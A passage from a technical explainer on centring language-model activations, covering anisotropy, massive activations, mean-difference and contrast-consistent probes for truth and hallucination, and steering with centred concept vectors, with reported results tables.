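To test the recipe, they compared the cosines between pairs of word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. The recipe raised word2vec's average score over seven datasets by 0.95 points and GloVe's by 2.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking. The largest gain was for GloVe on rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0. GloVe's score fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on the oldest and smallest dataset, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all seven. The tests apply both steps together, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from centring.

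The recipe raised scores on analogies by only 0.5 points for word2vec and 0.3 for GloVe. An example of an analogy is finding the word that relates to "Chicago" as "Texas" relates to "Houston". The usual method computes Texas − Houston + Chicago and looks for the word with the nearest direction. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction already cancels the common vector, but it does so only in part, because adding "Chicago" puts one copy back.

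### Measuring the narrow cone

Vectors that share a large common part lie in a narrow cone with its tip at the origin. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it by the average cosine between random pairs of vectors and by the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors.

The two are closely related. Rescale every vector to length 1 and call the average of the results u. The cosine of two vectors is now their dot product, and for pairs drawn independently, the average dot product is the dot product of the averages. Hence

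average cosine = u·u

If the original vectors all have the same length, u·u is the square of the second measure. It is also the grand mean's share of the total squared length, which centring removes. The square is (0.69/2.04)² = 0.11 for word2vec and 0.14 for GloVe. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured averages of 0.13 and 0.10 respectively on words from Wikipedia.

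Averaging word vectors to represent a sentence makes the cone narrower. An average of ten words keeps the whole common vector, but the squared length of the remainder falls to a tenth if the words' remainders are independent. The expected cosine between unrelated sentences is then 0.56 for word2vec and 0.63 for GloVe. Although the common vectors are of similar relative size in the two embeddings, Mu and Viswanath's recipe raised the agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity by 0.6 points for word2vec and 7.6 for GloVe.

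Language-model activations lie in much narrower cones. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and almost 1 in the last layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99 in 21 newer models with up to 14 billion parameters, measured at the layer where each model's representations of different languages overlapped most. At an average cosine of 0.99, centring removes about 99% of the squared length.

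Most of this common vector arises inside the network. Before the first layer, a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token in an embedding table. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.13 in the tables of five recent models and 0.45 in a sixth, the small SmolLM2-135M. The average is 0.02 in the table of Qwen3-32B, whereas Holmström and colleagues measured 0.99 in a middle layer of the smaller Qwen3-8B. The vectors in GPT-OSS-120B's table must be long in general, because their mean is very long but their average cosine is only 0.05. Shravan describes this model as about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the others because of its long mean vector.

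The narrow cone also appears outside the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which each token draws directly on earlier ones. Mamba instead summarises the earlier text in a running state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the states of Mamba-130M.

### A few very large coordinates

In many networks, a few coordinates produce most of the anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine into each coordinate's contribution and found that in two layers of the model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of it. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in a speech model, where the coordinate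 with the highest mean exceeds the next by several orders of magnitude in every layer after the input.

A coordinate with a large mean does little harm if it is nearly constant, because it raises every cosine by about the same amount and the differences between cosines still come from the other coordinates. If it also varies widely, it determines which vectors look alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates in that layer to zero barely changed the model's predictions.

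Centring removes the mean of such a coordinate but not its variance. In most of the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, subtracting the mean brought cosines considerably closer to human similarity ratings. Centring failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary the most. Also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives all coordinates equal variance, worked in those layers too. Like the independence rule, this method ignores correlations but corrects for differences in scale.

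In transformers, the most extreme values occur on only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and stay much the same whatever the input. The working definition in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) is that the largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

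Tokens with extreme values can distort a mean difference. Suppose the first token of every text has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, and all other tokens have values near zero there. That coordinate then averages about 60 over a 50-token text and about 30 over a 100-token text. If one class contains the 50-token texts and the other the 100-token texts, the class means differ by about 30 in that coordinate, which could outweigh every other entry of the mean difference. Leaving the extreme tokens out of the average removes this difference, but centring on the grand mean does not.

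### Where the common vector comes from

Researchers understand the origin of the extreme values fairly well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through the Llama and Qwen models. Because the first token has no tokens before it, the early layers process it in nearly the same way in every text and turn its vector toward one direction. A block in an early layer strongly amplifies vectors that point that way. Each later layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the large values persist until a block near the end cancels them. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme values when placed first.

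*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located the amplification in a single layer of Qwen3-4B. From that layer on, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input.

A model can be good without the extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, then repeated the training with an extra step that rescales each block's output. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better.

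This account covers a few special tokens, but the vectors of other tokens also point in similar directions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2 the average cosine similarity was above 0.99 between first tokens and 0.62 between the rest. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several competing explanations for anisotropy in general: word frequency, the use of one embedding table for both input and output, and the way information passes between tokens. The paper's own experiments suggest that training reinforces the cone. The directions that already dominate the activations receive an unusually large share of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights.

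A model whose vectors lie in a narrow cone can still perform well. Holmström and colleagues trained models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, and the two families that did best, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic.

### Why a high cosine can be harmless

Holmström and colleagues also tested whether the common vector distorts an index, from 0 to 1, of how thoroughly the languages mix. They computed the index from each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. Subtracting the mean activation changed it by only 0.003 on average.

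A short approximation suggests why. Write two vectors as h + a and h + b, where h is the common vector and a and b are much shorter and perpendicular to it. Then

cos(h + a, h + b) ≈ 1 − |a − b|²/(2|h|²)

Before centring, the cosine varies between pairs only through |a − b|, the distance between the two vectors. The cosines are all close to 1 but still rank the pairs by distance, which centring does not change. After centring, the cosine measures the angle between a and b. If all the centred vectors have the same length, a larger angle means a larger distance, so the cosines before and after centring give the same nearest neighbours.

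Cosine similarity can favour different classes before and after centring when the class means deviate from the common vector by different lengths. Suppose two classes have the means (100, 4, 0) and (100, 0, 1), and a new case is at (100, 1, 0.5). Its cosine is 0.9995 with the first mean and 0.9999 with the second, which is also the nearer mean. After we subtract a common vector of (100, 0, 0), the cosines become 0.89 and 0.45, which favours the first class. The uncentred cosine here ranks the classes by distance, while the centred cosine compares only the directions of the deviations. Which is better depends on whether the length of a deviation carries useful information.

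Centring also does not remove the directions of greatest variance. At the layers where Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models appeared to mix languages most, two principal components held 98% of the variance. A logistic probe could not identify which of ten languages a token came from using only these two components, but it was right 96–99% of the time using all the other directions. High-variance directions are a hazard when a mean difference is estimated from few examples, because the estimate has its largest errors along them.

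Differences in anisotropy between layers of the model GPT-J also did not predict where centring would improve steering. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, found that centring helped in most layers but not all. They had expected it to help most where the activations were most anisotropic.

### Image features and evenly spaced classes

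The feature vectors that an image-recognition network computes often share a common vector because many networks replace negative values with zero. No feature is then negative, so the mean vector is nonzero unless every feature is zero for every image. If each feature were an independent standard normal number with negative values set to zero, the average cosine between the feature vectors of two unrelated images would be about 1/π, or 0.32.

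*SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) centres such features to recognise new kinds of object from one or a few examples each. It subtracts the average feature vector of the images in the original training classes, rescales every vector to length 1, and applies the nearest-mean rule. On the standard miniImageNet benchmark, it beat earlier, more elaborate methods in three of five settings.

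Centring matters here because the rescaling depends on the origin, although centring alone would not have changed the nearest-mean rule. When the common vector is very long, all the vectors have almost the same length, so rescaling them without centring changes little. Rescaling after centring makes the rule compare directions, as in the example above, where the new case moved from the second class to the first.

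Centring has a different role in neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and that Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026) summarise in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*. When a network trains on a set of classes for long enough, the last-layer features of each class shrink toward their class mean. The class means, measured from the grand mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

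Here the grand mean is the centre of the figure, so the even spacing is visible only after centring. By Abrahao's identity, the average cosine alone cannot confirm even spacing. For example, four means at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a square, but their average pairwise cosine is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. In neural collapse, the cosine between every pair of centred means approaches the same value.

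The network's final-layer classifier also approaches the nearest-mean rule. The layer computes one dot product per class, and its weights come to point along the class means, measured from the grand mean. These centred means have nearly equal lengths, so the mean nearest to a case also has the largest dot product with it.

Bolatov and colleagues imposed this geometry from the start. They first trained a network together with Fisher's model of normal classes and let the class means move. Two of the three classes in an artificial dataset merged, and the network classified 66.6% of new cases correctly. It reached 99.4% when the class means were fixed at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each class had equal spread in every direction. On real images, the method was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

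These results concern classes that the network was trained to separate. A language model is trained to predict text, so there is no comparable reason to expect its activations for honest and deceptive answers, or for any other set of concepts, to be evenly spaced around their mean.

### Cosine features with and without centring

Alpman and Altun compare raw and centred cosines most directly as inputs to a probe. They used the method described earlier, which represents each prompt by its cosines to 600 reference sentences, with and without first subtracting the reference sentences' mean activation. The table gives the median AUROC over 12 pairs of models, with the probe trained on one model and tested on the other.

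| Task | Raw cosines | Centred cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Prompt injection, test prompts in Turkish | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Prompt injection, test prompts from another dataset | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Harmful requests | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Database queries against ordinary questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Truthfulness of statements | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Hard against easy mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.78 |

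Centring helped on five tasks and hurt slightly on two. The mathematics test has only 108 problems, so with equal classes, an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.04. A loss of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence that centring hurts. The gain of 0.18 on the other dataset is much larger than that standard error.

The two largest gains came where the test prompts differed most from the training prompts. A probe can learn to correct for a common vector that affects all its inputs equally, as long as the effect stays the same. If the prompts change, their cosines to the reference sentences can all shift together, and the probe responds as it would to a difference between the classes. Alpman and Altun attribute the raw score of 0.43 to such a shift, which reversed the ranking for some pairs of models.

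Centring on the reference sentences removes only part of the common vector, because those sentences come from encyclopedia passages and their mean differs from that of the test prompts. This difference remains in every centred vector, which may be why even the centred cosines reached only 0.61 on the other dataset.

Centring vectors before computing their cosines is a reasonable default, but a researcher still has to choose which mean to subtract and check the result on new data. A method that does not depend on the origin avoids that choice. Alpman and Altun's mean-difference probe, transferred from one model to the other by a rotation, scored higher than both kinds of cosine features on all seven tasks.

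## The mean difference as a probe for truth and hallucination

Probes built from mean differences began as ordinary linear classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to the output of each layer of several image-recognition networks. They called the classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because a probe measures one layer without changing the network.

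In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the input pixels misclassifies 99% of them. Probe error falls at almost every layer and reaches 31% near the output. No layer can add information about the photograph that the pixels lack, so the layers must be rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

A low probe error does not prove that a network has learned the concept. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% in a small handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs may fit its training examples by chance, making its readings meaningless.

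### Centring "Yes" and "No" separately

Labels are a problem when researchers want to know what a language model represents as true, because people may label the examples wrongly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed a probe that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. They write each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activation for each version. One of the two must be true. The probe converts the activations to probabilities of truth, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and training minimises the average of

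(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. But a probe that only detects the word "Yes" makes both terms zero, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.

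A simple additive model explains what this removes. Write the two activations for a question as

x⁺ = q + a⁺ + s·t

x⁻ = q + a⁻ − s·t

Here q is the content of the question, a⁺ and a⁻ are the effects of the two answer words, and t is the effect of truth. The number s is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is correct. If "Yes" is correct for a fraction p of the questions, the average of s is 2p − 1. Centring each version on its own mean gives

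x⁺ − μ⁺ = (q − q̄) + (s − 2p + 1)·t

x⁻ − μ⁻ = (q − q̄) − (s − 2p + 1)·t

where q̄ is the average question content. The answer words have disappeared. If "Yes" is correct half the time, 2p − 1 is zero and the truth part remains whole, which is why Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. With unbalanced answers, centring also removes part of the truth signal, as in the earlier example of subtracting group means. At 90% "Yes" it leaves 0.36 of the average difference between true and false statements, and at 100% nothing.

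Subtracting the grand mean of all the statements would not work, because the difference between a⁺ and a⁻ would remain. Separate centring matters here because the method has no labels. A researcher with labels and a balanced dataset would not need either kind of centring. Half of the true statements and half of the false ones would end in "Yes" and the rest in "No", so the effect of the answer words would cancel when we subtract one class mean from the other.

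Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labeled data gave 83.7%. The 71.2% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true, and Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

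They also tried a simpler method, which takes the first principal component of the differences between the two versions of each question. After centring, each difference is 2t or −2t plus noise, so this component should point along t. This method reached 70.1%. With labels, we could reverse the sign of the differences for questions whose answer is "No" and average them all, which would give the mean difference between true and false statements.

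In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found out why the two methods perform so similarly. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms at a time. On five datasets, the second term alone gave accuracies of 81–100%, while the first alone gave 60–70%. The second term rewards extreme probabilities, so it favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Contrast-consistent search therefore works when truth is one of the largest sources of variation.

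### What separate centring leaves in

Other features often vary more than truth does. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which each prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative and ends with one of two irrelevant, randomly chosen words, each used in half of the prompts. The two prompts in a contrast pair contain the same word, so its effect should cancel when we compare them. Yet on Mistral-7B, contrast-consistent search classified the reviews with an accuracy of only 0.53.

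Laurito and colleagues explain the failure by dropping the assumption that effects add. The model may also represent the combination of the answer word and the random word. Apart from the truth part, the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions would then be a + c for prompts with one random word and a − c for prompts with the other, where a comes from the answer word and c from the combination. Subtracting the two means removes a but leaves c or −c in every pair. If truth contributes 2 or −2 to the differences and the combination contributes 3 or −3, their variances are 4 and 9, so the first principal component separates the random words.

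They remedy this by centring within groups of similar prompts. They average the two versions of each pair, which cancels the truth part, and then cluster the averages. In this experiment, the clusters should correspond to the random words. Within each cluster, they subtract the "positive" mean and the "negative" mean separately. Accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for contrast-consistent search and from 0.51 to 0.81 for the principal-component method, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression with labels.

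The balance condition now applies to every group. The clustering program allowed groups of as few as five pairs. If half the reviews are positive and half negative, a random group of five has a 1 in 16 chance of being all positive or all negative, and centring would then delete the truth part from all five.

### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels again, along with the mean difference itself, which they called the mass-mean direction. They worked with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They made other datasets by negating the statements with "not" or joining two of them with "and" or "or". Three further datasets from earlier research contain more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims.

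To decide which activations to use, they took the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and its true counterpart about Toronto. They copied activations from the true prompt into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how much the model's answer moved toward "TRUE". The activations at the end of the statement and at its full stop had a strong effect. The probes use the activation at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

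With θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ for the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones, the probe is

p(x) = σ(θ·x)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark centre the data and use no intercept, so the threshold lies at the mean they subtracted.

A second version corrects for the within-class covariance Σ:

p(x) = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

Marks and Tegmark point out that this is Fisher's discriminant. They used it only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset, and otherwise used the plain mean difference.

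They preferred the plain version for new datasets because the best direction for separating the classes may not be the direction that represents truth. Suppose truth moves an activation by 1 or −1 along (1, 0). An unrelated feature varies along (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 3, and every direction has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean difference is (2, 0), which points in the direction of truth, but the unrelated feature adds so much variation to the scores that the probe misclassifies 29% of statements. Fisher's discriminant points almost exactly along (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the unrelated feature, and misclassifies 0.4%. Logistic regression finds nearly the same direction as Fisher's discriminant if it has enough data.

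The argument requires that the other feature be equally common among true and false statements. In the city dataset, true statements pair a city with its own country, so a model that represents only how closely two words are associated could separate them from false ones. Among negated statements, the false ones pair a city with its own country, as in "The city of Paris is not in France." If a is the effect of association, the mean difference is t + a for the plain statements and t − a for the negated ones. Pooling equal numbers of both gives t.

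Marks and Tegmark trained probes this way and found that adding the opposite statements improved accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever method produced the probe. The mean difference did worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and about as well in the larger ones.

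They also trained probes on text that states no facts, to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes were not just detecting probable text. However, the statements in the datasets are uncontroversial, so the results can't show whether the truth probes detect what is true or what is commonly believed.

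### Changing the model's verdict

If a direction represents truth, adding it to the activations for a false statement should make the model label the statement "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark tested this on Spanish translations. The table shows how far the intervention moved the model's answers, where 0 means no change and 1 means that false statements were as likely as true ones to get the label "TRUE".

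| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

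The mean difference has the larger effect in every row. In the opposite test, where the aim is to make true statements look false, logistic regression does better in the 70B model when the training data are about cities.

Part of the advantage may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it raises that probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true statements. This scaling gives the full vector θ for the mean difference, but for any other direction it gives only the part of θ along that direction, which is shorter. In the example above, Fisher's direction becomes (1.28, −0.96), which has a length of 1.6 instead of 2 and moves the activation only 1.28 along the truth direction.

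In the last row, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text, which is a poor guide to truth on many datasets, changes the model's verdicts almost as much as the best truth direction does. Marks and Tegmark suggest that adding it works because probable translations are nearly always true, with a correlation of 0.95 between probability and truth in the 70B model. Changing a model's verdict is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth rather than something correlated with it.

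The mean difference has since become a standard method. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares it, under the name *mass-mean*, with logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap.

### How much of the signal lies along the mean difference

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how well the mean difference detects hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three datasets that pair correct answers with hallucinated ones: TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and two dialogue collections, HaluEval and FaithDial. The models read these answers rather than writing their own. Lee and colleagues built the probes from activations on the last token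 and tested them on examples left out of training.

The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations. The last column converts each figure into the distance between the class averages, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Probe | AUROC | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 | 1.4 |
| Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 | 2.0 |
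| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 | 2.1 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 | 2.4 |
| Logistic regression, mean difference projected out | 0.499 | 0 |

One of the paper's tables labels the 0.834 "Fisher", but that figure is for the mean difference without a covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues do divide every measurement by its standard deviation before fitting any probe, so their mean difference is close to Bickel and Levina's independence rule.

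They interpret the fall to 0.499 as evidence that the signal consists overwhelmingly of a shift in the mean. But projecting out the mean difference makes the class means equal, so a linear probe cannot do better than a constant on its training data. The means are still nearly equal on new examples from the same dataset, so we should expect an AUROC near 0.5 whatever else distinguishes the classes.

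The earlier example of two measurements with a correlation of 0.9 shows the same pattern. The class means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so only the first measurement has a mean difference. The mean difference alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and Fisher's discriminant, which also uses the second measurement, has 0.95. Projecting out the mean difference removes the first measurement, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. It would also fall to 0.50 if the mean difference alone had an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.94.

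The AUROC of 0.834 is more informative. It means that the mean difference ranks about five out of six pairs correctly, and its improvement over guessing is 74% of the best probe's. In the individual combinations, the AUROC ranges from 0.80 to 0.87 and is always at least 0.088 lower than that of logistic regression with a strong penalty.

Most of the shortfall comes from ignoring correlations. Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage uses the same class means and closes 73% of the gap. The datasets have between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, and each activation vector has about 4,000 numbers, so estimating the covariance is hard but feasible. Using the estimate without enough shrinkage still hurts performance. Whitening the activations before fitting the penalised logistic regression lowered its AUROC to 0.790. A small neural network differed from logistic regression by at most 0.002, although Lee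 and colleagues note that another study found non-linear probes better at flagging individual tokens in free text.

Contrast-consistent search reached only 0.537 on the same activations. It was designed for pairs in which the same question is answered "Yes" and then "No", but a correct and a hallucinated answer usually differ in much more than one word.

### Different datasets, different directions

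The mean differences of the three datasets point in very different directions. Their average cosine is 0.12, compared with about 0.01 for random directions in a space of the same dimension. Estimation error does not explain this, because when Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the mean differences of the halves had a cosine of 0.85.

They take the contrast between 0.85 and 0.12 as a sign that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. However, the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of writing wrong answers, so the cosines would show the same pattern if the probes partly detected how the datasets were made. Answer length, at least, does not explain the pattern, since length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61.

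The mean difference did worse on answers that a model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues took the mean difference for prepared answers and applied it to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, of which 370 were hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477, about one standard error below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The mean difference for the generated answers was nearly perpendicular to the one for the prepared answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

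Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth is easier to read in larger models has held up better. Lee and colleagues trained logistic probes on 25 models, and the average AUROC rose from 0.90 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.97 for one with 70 billion.

Changing the writing style harms probes less than changing the dataset. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question, with a correct and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. The probes were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100 in all four styles.

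On average, changing the style lowered AUROC by 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the mean difference. The clinical notes, full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, were the hardest style for all four models, and the mean difference had its advantage of 0.070 on them. The study used the layers that suited logistic regression best, so the comparison did not favour the mean difference. But all four models were tested on the same hundred questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

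The paper attributes the advantage to the penalty on the logistic weights, which it suggests tied the probe too closely to textbook style. It seems at least as likely that the penalty was too weak, since there were thousands of measurements and only 800 training examples. A stronger penalty moves logistic regression toward the mean difference, as derived in an earlier section, so it should reduce the gap between the two. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957 by making the penalty a thousand times stronger.

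The logistic probe's AUROC fell more on other exams, by 0.12 on one set of questions and 0.21 on another. Rewriting questions from the second set in the style of the first did not help; the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals. By elimination, the study's suspected cause is the way the exam's wrong answers were written.

The best threshold also depended on the style. For one model, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 on the logistic probe's output across the four styles. If each style only adds its own vector to every activation, subtracting each style's mean would let one threshold work for all four, provided that correct and wrong answers are equally common in each.

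### A baseline without activations

A probe can score well by detecting facts about the prompt that are visible without looking inside the model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested for this in their study of contradictory instructions. Their benchmark has 41 conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires JSON (a structured data format) and a user message that requires plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of the conflicts, so the researchers balanced the two outcomes before training the probes.

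Their baseline, mentioned in the first section, is a classifier given only metadata about the conflict and the instructions. The table adds their results for two more models, in balanced accuracy at the best layer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
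| Fisher's discriminant | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In all three models, the mean difference does about as well as the metadata. It may use different information, but its accuracy is not evidence that it does. A score of 0.81 would have looked like a clear success if compared only with the guessing rate of 0.5. The probes scored just under 0.50 on shuffled labels, but this common check would not have exposed the problem, because shuffling also destroys the link between the metadata and the outcome.

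Fisher's discriminant beats the metadata classifier by 16 to 20 percentage points, though a better baseline might narrow the gap. The metadata classifier adds up a separate weight for each property of the prompt, so it cannot represent combinations of properties. Suppose a model writes JSON whenever either the system or the user asks for it. Whether it follows the system then depends on the combination of the conflict type and which side asked for JSON. Activations can represent that combination, and a probe could use it without detecting any process that weighs the system against the user.

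Transfer between types of conflict was also poor. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained Fisher's discriminant on one category of instruction and tested it on another, the average balanced accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. When they trained and tested it on the same category, the averages were 0.68 and 0.65, still far below the results for all the conflicts together, although these probes had less training data.

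## Concept vectors built by subtracting an average over many concepts

A truth probe can be built by subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. Many concepts, such as science fiction and curiosity, have no clear opposite. A researcher who wants a direction for one of them still needs a second average to subtract, and has to decide what to include in it.

### A baseline of general text

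In December 2023 Jorgensen and colleagues proposed estimating the common vector from general text, and called the method mean-centring. They average a model's activations over a target dataset, subtract the average over a sample resembling the model's training text, and steer the model with the result.

The subtraction matters for steering because adding too large a vector turns any model's output into nonsense. Suppose the common vector has length 100, the behaviour adds a perpendicular component of length 5, and the output stays coherent only if the added vector has length 10 or less. Scaled to length 10, the raw target average contains about 0.5 units of the behaviour, while the centred average contains 10.

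In their first experiment, GPT-2 Small continued toxic internet comments, and two classifiers rated the continuations for toxicity and positive sentiment. The target dataset was loving text written by GPT-3.5. The centred vector reduced toxicity and raised positive sentiment more than the uncentred average of the same texts. A vector built from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. Subtracting an average over general text removes only what the target texts share with text in general, so the "loving" vector probably also contains some of GPT-3.5's style.

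In the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-2 Small continue fantasy, science fiction and sports stories for 80 tokens while steering it toward a different genre. Words typical of the new genre became more frequent, and words typical of the original genre became less frequent. Because they compared the results only with an unsteered model, the experiment shows that the vectors can steer the model but not that centring improves them.

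The third gives the clearest numbers. A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as answering "England:" with "London". The simplest way to get one is to average the activations over prompts that contain worked examples of the task. On six tasks, adding this average at layer 15 of GPT-J gave an accuracy of 29.2%, and subtracting the general mean first raised it to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, and the other four tasks improved only slightly.

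### "Love" minus "hate"

Before mean-centring, researchers often steered with the activation for one prompt minus the activation for a contrasting one, such as "Love" minus "Hate". ojorgensen calls this a counterbalanced subtraction and points out that it cancels the common vector but leaves l − k, where l and k are the parts specific to love and hate. Adding l − k therefore steers toward "less hate" as well as "more love".

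How much this matters depends on how the model represents the two concepts. If hate is exactly the reverse of love, then k = −l and the difference is 2l, which has the same direction as l. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with l, and half of its squared length comes from −k, which reduces hate. If both vectors share a component for strong feeling, the subtraction removes it.

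Subtracting a second concept can be useful. ojorgensen steered GPT-2 Small with a fantasy-minus-sports vector on a story that opened with a boy kicking a football, and the continuation moved to a magical creature by a lake. One example proves little, but subtracting sports clearly helps with that prompt.

In the toxicity experiment, the centred loving vector also outperformed the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the centred vector came from a whole dataset and the other from a pair of words.

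### The emotion-vector procedure

A researcher who wants vectors for many concepts can use the average over all of them as the baseline for each one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They stress that the vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

The model first wrote 12 short stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Every emotion has the same mix of topics, so the topics contribute about equally to each emotion's average.

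The researchers then averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Starting there also excludes the first token, which has the extreme values described earlier.

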